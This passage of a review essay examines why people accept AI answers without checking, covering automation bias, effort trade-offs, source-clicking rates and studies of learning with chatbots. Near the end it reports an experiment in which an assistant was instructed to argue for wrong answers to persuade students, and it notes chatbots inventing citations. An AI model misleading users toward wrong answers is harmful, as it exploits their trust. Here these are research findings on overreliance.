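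A chatbot that gets half of these simple puzzles wrong is also unusual. *Imperfectly Imperfect* had language models take such tests while imitating particular people, and even then GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting wrong answer only once in 2,400 responses. Participants in the Shaw and Nave experiments had good reason to expect ChatGPT to solve a short arithmetic problem, and most had no feedback to correct that expectation. They may have been applying a sensible habit in a situation the researchers had designed to make it fail.

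### Whether surrender differs from automation bias

Psychologists described something similar long before chatbots. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka wrote about automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own watchfulness. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no warning light came on. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it. Giving the ball's price as 10 cents because ChatGPT did looks like an error of commission.

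Shaw and Nave answer that automation bias concerns particular errors in response to particular tools, while cognitive surrender is a broader dependence on AI for what to believe. People who surrender, they write, follow the AI, stop deliberating altogether, and may come to regard its reasoning as their own. Someone who adopts a correct answer without thinking has also surrendered, though researchers studying automation bias would not count an error.

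Surrender and automation bias are defined differently, but the three experiments do little to show that they differ in practice. The main evidence for surrender is that people gave the AI's wrong answers, which is also how one would measure errors of commission. Confidence rose too, and Nave calls lower accuracy combined with higher confidence the signature of surrender. But a person who makes an ordinary error of commission presumably also believes that the machine is right. Marcoccia and colleagues point to another similarity: in earlier research, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias, much as bonuses and feedback reduced surrender.

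Automation bias and surrender should be easiest to tell apart when the AI is right, because automation bias then causes no errors, while surrender still leaves people without an understanding of the answer. Detecting that lack of understanding requires a later test without the AI, since it doesn't show up in accuracy scores. The closest evidence comes from Gajos and Mamykina, who used a simulated AI that never made a mistake. People who saw its recommendations chose better meals, but afterwards they knew no more about nutrition than people who had only been told whether their own choices were right.

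## The view that people check when checking is worth the effort

People may also accept an AI's answer because they have judged, perhaps without noticing, that checking it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) defend this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They agree with Buçinca and colleagues that people avoid mental effort, but deny that overreliance is a fixed feature of the mind. They point out that people seldom use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, and overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. If people choose when to check, then making checks easier or mistakes more serious should reduce overreliance, without a design that forces anyone to think.

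### Weighing effort against gain

The framework comes from behavioural economics. A person who receives an AI's suggestion can rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it herself or checking the suggestion. Each option has a subjective utility, which is the value she places on it after weighing its likely benefits (a right answer, money, satisfaction) against the time and effort it takes. She chooses the option with the higher utility. She can weigh the options roughly and unconsciously, since people usually put in only as much effort as they need for a satisfactory result.

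On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it reduces the effort of engaging with the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that the explanations in most earlier experiments did not do this. For example, judging an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as hard as guessing the meal's total calories. They therefore predicted that explanations would help most when the task was hard and the explanation easy to use. They also predicted that higher pay would reduce overreliance, and that people would give up more money for explanations that saved them more work.

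### Five experiments with mazes

To test these predictions, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online participants solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

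In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too. In the second experiment, another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which takes much more effort to follow. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people with the highlighted route, and about as often as people with no explanation.

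In the fourth experiment, 114 people each solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The table shows the main comparisons, apparently in log-odds, where zero means no difference and each additional point multiplies the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 2.7.

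| Mazes | Comparison | Extra overreliance in the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No route v. highlighted route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | No route v. highlighted route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | No route v. highlighted route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written v. highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Written v. highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
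| Hard | 1-cent v. 50-cent bonus | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route helps more in harder mazes, as the framework implies, although the intervals overlap. The result for easy mazes is weak evidence because people followed far fewer wrong suggestions there even without an explanation, which left little room for improvement. The comparison between written and highlighted routes is stronger evidence because both contained the same information and differed mainly in how much effort they took to use.

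The effect of the bonus fits both this view and the previous one, as does Shaw and Nave's result with bonuses and feedback. But the fourth experiment also compared people with and without the highlighted route, which made the answer easier to check. The difference between them was 2.47, well over twice the effect of paying people fifty times as much for getting the answer right.

The third experiment explored how far overreliance could fall. For 15 people, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. The sample was small. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it warned people of errors more than it explained the route, and an AI that could detect its errors this reliably could usually correct them before suggesting a route.

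In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer. After each choice, the price of the explanation moved towards the point where the person would be equally happy with either option. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. These sums are tiny, as 19 credits were worth just under 2 cents, but they follow the predicted order and measure the value of an explanation separately from its effect on mistakes.

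Mazes suit the theory unusually well, because anyone can see where the walls are. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the relevant text highlighted. They stopped both early because no large effect was emerging. They suspect the hard version wasn't hard, because people could skim even the longer passages. They may be right, but finding a sentence in a text is much closer to ordinary chatbot use than solving a maze is. The theory is also flexible enough to fit results that seem to count against it. When explanations failed in medium mazes, the researchers suggested that the mazes were not hard enough, and they reinterpret Buçinca's forcing designs as a way of making it harder to rely on the AI. Unless researchers measure effort and gain independently, as in the fifth experiment, they can fit almost any result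 to the theory afterwards.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take extremely long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. A person who can see the route can check the AI's answer in seconds and save her effort for the mazes it got wrong.

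Most explanations in this research instead show which features influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects. The praise is real, so the highlights look convincing, and a reader finds the mistake only by reading on to the reviewer's disappointed conclusion. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, because a sentence from a trusted source stating that he was born in Ulm is enough to verify the answer.

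To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They then looked at whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where people could verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, a recommendation with only a confidence score worked just as well as one with an explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment.

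Even a good explanation may allow only a partial check. If the route an AI shows through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit could still be right, and a person who rejects the route has to solve the maze herself. If she were asked which of three exits is nearest, a route to one would hardly help, because she would need to compare all three. No explanation can establish whether a defendant will commit another crime, since that depends partly on things nobody can know yet.

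For chatbots, this suggests that a link to a source is more useful than a longer explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that organisations offer to their customers, supports this. Sources make an answer easier to check, whereas explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. In one experiment the review summarises, adding explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers.

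### A rule for when to check

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how these considerations fit together. Checking is worthwhile when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking finds and fixes the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose an error would cost $10 and checking catches half of all errors. If the AI is 90% accurate, checking an answer is worth up to 0.10 × 0.5 × $10, or 50 cents. If it is 99% accurate, checking is worth only 5 cents. For someone who values her time at $15 an hour, checking is worth at most two minutes in the first case and 12 seconds in the second.

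Checking can also do harm, as it did for User B in the earlier example, who rejected more right answers than wrong ones. The value of a check, before subtracting its cost, is then

(chance AI is wrong × chance of fixing the error × loss) − (chance AI is right × chance of abandoning a right answer × loss)

Suppose checking leads a person to abandon one in every 100 right answers, and each one abandoned also costs her 10 dollars. The check is still worth 41 cents with the 90% accurate AI, but it loses her about 5 cents with the 99% accurate one, so she should skip it there even if it takes no time. A person who checks a very accurate AI therefore has to be very good at recognising right answers, not just at finding mistakes.

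As AI improves, accepting its answers without checking becomes more reasonable, which can increase the number of mistakes that get through. Suppose each missed mistake costs $10, and a check costs 20 cents, catches half of all mistakes and never makes a right answer wrong. Checking then saves money only while the AI is less than 96% accurate. An AI that is 95% accurate makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and people who check every answer miss 25 of them. If the AI is 97% accurate, it makes only 30 mistakes, but all 30 get through because nobody checks.

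The users are still better off with the second AI because they save 200 dollars' worth of checking and lose only 50 dollars more through errors. But the person who saves the effort does not always bear the loss from a mistake. A consultant who passes a chatbot's figures to a client may consider only her own embarrassment if they are wrong, and so check less than the client would want.

### When it is reasonable to defer

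The rule implies that following an AI without checking can be the right decision, even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has chosen well whatever the outcome, just as a patient who went to the best doctor in the world chose well even if the treatment failed. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, which is close to Guo and colleagues' standard.

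Opinion 512, which gives ethics guidance to American lawyers, similarly makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). Lawyers may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", but they must still review a document before filing it.

Most chatbot users have done no such testing, and their own experience is a poor substitute. They learn nothing about an AI's accuracy from answers they never check, and checking a few dozen tells them only a little. An AI that is wrong one time in ten will still get 30 answers in a row right about 4% of the time. To be as sure that an AI is at least 99% accurate as 30 correct answers would make them that it is at least 90% accurate, a person would need to check about 300 answers without finding a mistake.

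An average is also of limited use for a particular question. Fok and Weld mention photographers who normally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research suggesting that such knowledge can help AI users too. In three fields, people were better at detecting a system's errors when they had read descriptions of where it tended to go wrong.

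The rule also leaves out what people learn by checking. It includes only the loss if the current answer is wrong, but a student who works out why an answer is correct may be able to answer later questions without the AI. That benefit does not shrink as the AI becomes more accurate.

### How often people open the sources

Browsing records suggest that people seldom compare AI answers with their sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to these pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, according to the Pew Research Center. They clicked on an ordinary search result in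 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. This rate was still lower after adjusting for the length and form of the query, but summaries may have appeared more often for questions that needed less reading.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found a similar pattern on American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. These figures are not directly comparable as rates of checking, because many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, and some requests, such as for a birthday poem, leave nothing to verify. The ChatGPT figure rose to about 13% when people were also browsing academic or developer sites. These users may have had more to lose from a mistake, or may just have needed the full paper or the software.

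People describe themselves as more careful than this. Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news said in a Reuters Institute survey that they always or often click through to the original sources. Chatbot users are unusually interested in news, so some of the difference may reflect what they actually do. But in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), researcher Amy Ross Arguedas warned that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds best.

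People may not open the sources even when explicitly asked to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students' click and hover rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12% and 22% of references. The sample is tiny, and the students may have already known some of the answers. Still, opening the sources would sometimes have been informative. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that 11.0% of 98,020 claims in Google's summaries had no support in the cited pages, though an unsupported claim can still be true.

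Low rates of checking could mean that people accept answers without thinking, or that they sensibly ignore the sources when they only want to know something minor, such as how long a film is. Those who care most about the kind of engagement can also object that clicks and other logs miss any checking that readers do in their heads. Checking is also harder in some places than in others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference sources as obstacles in poorer regions, so readers there may leave a link unopened to save effort or money rather than out of indifference.

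Academic citations are harder for the effort view to explain, because confirming that a paper exists usually takes less than a minute. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 31 of 75 researchers who used AI said they often or very often came across invented citations. Yet 13 of 75 admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. The effort view can still explain this if authors expect no consequences. In the same survey, 80% of 30 reviewers had never suspected a submission of containing fake references.

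A better test of this view is whether people check more when an answer is more likely to be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a GPT-4.1 chatbot whose initial answers were wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. Checking varied greatly from person to person but hardly at all from question to question, and people were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones.

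Whether people check seems to depend more on habit than on weighing the effort for each answer. People did check somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the effort view implies, and those who trusted chatbots checked much less. But their judgment was unreliable, since people who said they knew the topic well were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. They also had little reason to vary their behaviour in the experiment, because every question had the same search button and the same 10 pence bonus.

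With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, even a perfect check would have earned an average bonus of 5 pence, which pays for about 14 seconds at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. The 82 people who checked every time must have had other reasons, such as curiosity or a wish to be good participants. Those reasons could be counted as benefits too, but that makes it hard to predict who will check. Effort also doesn't explain why people agreed more with wrong answers from a version of the chatbot that used emojis and a friendly tone, since its answers were no harder to check.

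## The view that the kind of engagement matters more than the amount

A person can check an AI's answer, correct it and still not understand it. Suppose a third student gets the chatbot's wrong answer about summer, looks the question up in an encyclopedia and changes "closer to the sun" to "the tilt of the Earth's axis". She has put in effort and her homework is now right, but she may be no more able to explain why a tilt should make July warmer than January than the classmate who copied the wrong answer.

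On the third view, people's understanding afterwards depends mainly on where they directed their mental effort. Someone who uses an AI to build her own explanation will be able to explain the matter later, but she would gain little beyond the result if she worked just as hard at getting a result from the AI. Effort still matters because building an explanation requires it, but extra minutes or messages spent getting an answer should add little understanding. This would fit Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation learned little from its explanations.

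### A trial with an unfamiliar programming library

The most detailed evidence comes from the trial with professional programmers that Fan summarises. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs: a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

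All participants had written instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The researchers paid every participant $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. They also told participants that a quiz would follow, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

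The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and nobody could use AI for it. It tested whether people could find errors in code, read code and explain the ideas behind the library. Those who had worked with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The reported gap was 4.15 points, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). (4.15 out of 27 is about 15%, slightly less than the gap between the percentages.) All 26 people with the assistant completed both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

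Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors. The median developer in that group saw three error messages, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors, such as a misspelled variable name, had nothing to do with Trio. Others came from misunderstanding the library, such as passing Trio the result of a function when it needed the function itself. Fixing that mistake without help requires working out how Trio starts its tasks, which is the sort of thing the quiz covered. The gap between the groups' scores was largest on the questions about finding errors.

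The researchers did not regard all struggle as useful. Fixing a misplaced bracket takes effort but doesn't teach someone Trio. In a pilot with 20 people, those without AI lost a lot of time to ordinary Python syntax, so the main trial included hints about it.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns, according to what they asked, how often they asked and how much time they spent coding.

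| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
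| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation followed by questions | Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The four people who debugged with the AI spent the most time and scored the lowest. They sent 5 to 15 messages each, so anyone measuring engagement by minutes or messages would have ranked them near the top. The seven who asked conceptual questions also met many errors, but they resolved them on their own and finished nine minutes sooner.

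In both delegation and generation followed by questions, the assistant wrote the code and the person put it into the file, so the finished programs alone would not show which pattern someone had used. The two people who used the second pattern then asked follow-up questions until they understood the code. They took four and a half minutes longer than the delegators and scored more than twice as high.

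Time on the task does not explain the differences in quiz scores. When the groups are weighted by size, the twelve people in the three low-scoring patterns averaged 33% on the quiz and took about 24 minutes, while the twelve in the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69% and took about 23 minutes. Retyping the AI's code by hand made nine people about as slow as the group without AI, but they scored no better than the nine who pasted it.

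### Small groups that chose their own pattern

Each pattern included two to seven people, so the averages are rough. Individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, judging by the reported effect size. An average of two such scores has a standard error of about 15 points, so the 86% could easily have been much lower or higher with two other people.

People also chose their own pattern of use, and the choice may reflect what they already understood. A developer who is lost has more errors to paste into the chat, so weak understanding could lead to repeated debugging instead of resulting from it. Someone who already knows how similar libraries work can ask better questions about this one, and about 70% of the AI group had used such a library before. Anthropic says that the analysis of the patterns does not show what caused the scores. Researchers would have to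 assign people to a kind of use to find that out.

Even the right way of using AI may lower scores. The twelve high scorers did about as well as the whole group of developers without AI (69% and 67%), but they were only the better half of their own group. The better half of the developers without AI would also have scored well above their group's average.

The labels also describe the patterns only loosely. Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging requests in the whole trial, but the four people in the debugging pattern sent at least 20 messages in total, so most of these must have been about something else.

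Requests for explanation were also more common than the contrast between the patterns suggests. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for an explanation at least once. The group asked for explanations more often than for code (79 requests to 51), but still did worse on the quiz. Asking how something works may be a sign that a person wants to understand it, but she also has to do something with the reply.

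The randomised part of the trial gives the view some support without relying on the patterns. Access to the assistant lowered understanding but barely changed the total time, which fits the idea that people spent the time differently. They spent less of it actively coding and more reading and writing messages. However, they also rated the task as easier, so they may have thought less. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

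Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which do more of the work without detailed instructions. Some participants spent several minutes on a single message, rereading the task and rewording their question, which may itself have taught them something.

### Learning from a summary and from links

Reading allows a different test, because researchers can give people the same facts in forms that leave them more or less to work out themselves. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 people. In a typical experiment, people used either ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search to research a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, for as long as they liked. They then wrote advice to a friend.

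Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that people who had used a chatbot felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and contained fewer facts. Other participants, who read the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used, found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it.

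*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the difference remained when Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people identical facts. They did this to rule out the possibility that Google had simply shown people more varied material. Each person typed a single query and saw the results either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The difference also remained when everyone used Google to research a healthier lifestyle and only the format varied, with some people getting the usual links and others an AI Overview.

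These experiments make it unlikely that the content of the answers explains the difference. They provide less evidence about whether the kind of engagement matters more than the amount, because people who got summaries also spent less time learning. Their knowledge may have been shallower because they connected less of what they read or because they spent less time reading.

The measures are also open to doubt. Melumad and Yun judged depth of knowledge by participants' own ratings and the advice they wrote. Someone who cares less about the task may write shorter advice while knowing just as much, and Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. But the difference also appeared in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants personally.

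In an experiment with about 800 people, those who used a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who had searched with Google, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Only about one in four opened any of the links. Melumad suspects that people have little motivation to dig further once they have a summary. But the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, commenting in Science News Explores, said chatbot users could get some of the same benefit as people who search if they followed the links or checked the facts. In his opinion, the tool's effect therefore depends on how people use it.

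### Twenty minutes with ChatGPT or Google

Researchers can separate the kind of work from the time it takes by giving everyone the same amount of time. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) did this in *Cognitive ease at a cost* with 91 students at a German university, none of whom studied medicine, pharmacy or biology. The students had to advise a fictitious friend on whether the mineral nanoparticles in some sunscreens were dangerous. They were randomly assigned to research the question with either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Everyone had exactly 20 minutes for research, and then wrote a recommendation with reasons, without notes.

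Before writing, the students filled in a questionnaire based on cognitive load theory. People can hold only a little in mind at once, and the theory distinguishes three demands on that capacity. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented, for instance when a reader has to find the relevant paragraph on a cluttered page. Germane load is the work of organising the material into something one understands and can use again. In principle, researchers can use the theory to measure the kind of effort as well as the total.

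| Measure | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic load (1–7) | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Extraneous load (1–7) | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Germane load (1–7) | 4.79 | 3.14 |
| Relevant points in the written reasons (0–7) | 1.87 | 1.20 |

ChatGPT made the research easier in every respect, most of all in germane load, the mental effort that is supposed to produce learning. The students who used it also gave fewer good reasons. Stadler and colleagues had not been sure beforehand which group would do better, because students who spend less effort sorting through websites could have more left for understanding the topic. On average, these students do not seem to have used the saved effort that way.

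All the students had 20 minutes, but the researchers acknowledge that the ChatGPT users may have finished much sooner and then had to wait. The researchers did not examine the search and chat logs, so they cannot say how the students spent the time.

They also tested whether germane load explained the difference in the written reasons, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable. The path through germane load was statistically reliable (0.15), while the remaining direct effect of the tool was not (0.19). However, the direct effect is the larger of the two, and a sample of 91 is too small to distinguish it from zero, so these results don't establish their conclusion that germane load accounts for the whole effect.

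The questionnaire may also have measured how demanding the task felt overall. The three kinds of load were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.56. Extraneous load should hinder learning, yet students who reported more of it gave slightly better reasons, perhaps only because Google users scored higher on both. The statement that Stadler and colleagues quote as an example of germane load is about how difficult it was to connect the main points, so a student might agree with it because she had failed to connect them.

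The score for the written reasons is the number of points a student mentioned out of seven, such as the risk of inhaling particles from sprays. It is a better measure of how many points students cover than of how well they connect them. Both groups scored low, and no student mentioned more than four points. A current model might well list most of the seven in its first reply, and students could then score higher by remembering the list.

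The two groups did not differ reliably in what they recommended. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 were in favour of the sunscreen and 9 were against it, while of the 47 Google users, 24 were in favour and 15 against. Melumad and Yun, by contrast, found that advice based on chatbot summaries was more alike. But they compared whole texts, which can have similar content and wording even when their verdicts are as divided as these students' were.

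### What searching adds

Suppose someone reads on one website that she should plant tomatoes in mid-May, and on another that she should plant them after the last frost. To reconcile the two, she has to work out that the first website was written for a place with frosts until early May. She now has a rule instead of a date, and can advise a friend in a colder town. A chatbot might have answered that she should plant after the last frost, usually in mid-May. This answer contains the same facts and is clearer than either website, but it gives her no reason to ask how the frost and the date are related.

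When searching, the gardener must also have some idea of what she is looking for to choose which page to open, and she must judge what matters for her garden to decide what to keep. If two pages contradict each other, she learns that the question is in dispute, which a summary may leave out. Melumad calls these demands friction and argues that they give people a deeper and more original understanding of a topic because people have put the information together themselves.

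Not all friction is useful, though. Much of the work of searching is closing pop-ups and skimming useless pages, and readers gain little or nothing from it. Textbooks have always selected and connected material for their readers, and few teachers would replace them with unsorted web pages. But a good textbook also sets exercises, which require readers to make some of those connections themselves.

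The same could be true of a chatbot. The two developers who asked questions about finished code had skipped most of the difficulty of writing it, but they worked to understand it afterwards. A gardener given a summary could likewise ask what would change if she lived further north. The reading experiments show that people given a summary seldom ask such questions unprompted.

How much connecting of information is useful probably depends on the person. Stadler and colleagues cite Seufert's model, in which people manage their own learning best when a task is moderately difficult, because they see no need to when it is too easy and lack the capacity when it is too hard. Researching sunscreen with Google seems to have required some thought from the students in their study while remaining manageable. A twelve-year-old given the same 20 minutes might have found that too hard and learned more from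 ChatGPT.

### Fitting the patterns to ICAP

ICAP ranks learning from passive through active and constructive to interactive. It seems to fit this view well because it classifies what learners do instead of how long they do it. Stadler and colleagues use ICAP to interpret their result, suggesting that recalling what a chatbot said involves shallower processes than inferring something from several sources. Shen and Tamkin did not use ICAP, but their six patterns can be roughly classified with the rules that Zhuang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues developed for chats.

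| Pattern | Messages | Use of the replies | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Passive | Passive | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Active, then passive | Increasingly passive | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Active | Mostly passive | 24% |
| Conceptual questions | Active | Constructive | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Passive to active | Passive to active | 68% |
| Generation followed by questions | Passive, then active | Active | 86% |

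The messages alone predict the scores poorly. Reporting a specific error and asking about a specific concept both count as active, yet people who mostly reported errors scored 24% and people who asked about concepts scored 65%. How people used the replies distinguishes these two patterns better, since those who asked about concepts wrote their own code. Even so, the scores don't follow the order ICAP predicts. Asking for clarification counts only as active, but the two people who did so after generating their code outscored those who worked constructively. With groups this small, that could be chance.

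ICAP fits worst at its top level, interactive engagement. Repeated debugging is interactive in form, because the person and the AI take turns and each message responds to the one before. Zhuang and colleagues list revising work after feedback and applying suggestions among the typical signs of interactive engagement, and someone could do both by pasting in one fix after another. But that person is effectively passive if the AI finds every error and supplies every idea.

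Zhuang and colleagues took precautions against this problem. They classified whole conversations instead of single messages, and required signs that the student was building on the AI's replies. They also judged engagement by the student's own words, because a long, well-organised AI reply can make an exchange look thoughtful when the student has typed only "explain" or "fix this". Two researchers and GPT-5.5 tested the scheme on 200 conversations and agreed least often about the active category. The boundaries were hard to draw between general and specific requests, and between specific requests and those that contain reasoning.

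Students' own impressions of how engaged they are can also be misleading. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported a marked increase in their cognitive engagement but then did worse on a test than students who had used traditional methods. Quick, personal replies can make a chat feel absorbing even to someone who is only reading them.

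The kind of engagement also depends on the task. On the platform that Zhuang and colleagues studied, many conversations consisted only of ready-made requests. Among conversations in which students typed something themselves, 41% were constructive or interactive when students were writing their own learning materials, compared with 19% when they were reviewing other students' work and 10% when they were practising on existing questions. Students who had written a draft had something of their own to defend and revise, while those facing a question with one right answer mostly wanted the answer. Each task had its own AI assistant, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a student who engages passively in one task may engage more actively in another.

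Wanting to learn is not always enough, either. In the web programming course that Jin and colleagues studied, nearly all the students said they had a strategy for using the chatbot, and most described themselves as cautious. Yet they relied on it in much the same way whether or not they had already mastered the material, although their own effort would have been most useful on material they had not mastered. Of 91 students surveyed, 17 had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it. One wanted to ask "questions more geared toward learning rather than finding answers". Another could not find a wording that stopped the chatbot from giving away the solution.

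## Whether feedback and incentives make people check

If people accept AI answers because checking hasn't seemed worth the effort, then paying them for accuracy and telling them about errors should make them check more, since both raise the value of a check under the rule in the section on effort. If people accept answers by default, without weighing anything, much of that acceptance should continue despite payment and feedback. The two predictions overlap, because those who think acceptance is the default also expect payment and feedback to prompt some thought. Shaw and Nave found that payment and feedback together raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%, which fits either view. Newer experiments vary only one of the two, and their results are harder to reconcile with either view.

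### Motive, ability and information

A cook asks a chatbot for three-quarters of 240 grams, and it answers 160. A bonus might motivate her to do the calculation herself, but it will only help if she is able to do it. If she instead knows that the chatbot's last four answers were wrong, she can reject this one without doing the calculation, but she would have rejected the correct answer, 180, just as quickly.

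Payment mainly affects people's motivation. Feedback mainly gives them information about the AI, but it also shows them how good their own answers are, and being wrong may bother them enough to make them try harder. An experiment that offers payment and feedback together cannot show which of these effects mattered. A fall in overreliance also doesn't show that people checked the AI's advice, because they may just have started ignoring it.

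### Feedback without payment

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that offered no money for accuracy. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded them.

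The second experiment repeated this with 128 students and no feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or none, and gave half of them a bare hint ("The correct answer is", followed by one of the options) instead of a conversation. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, always with feedback.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
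|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

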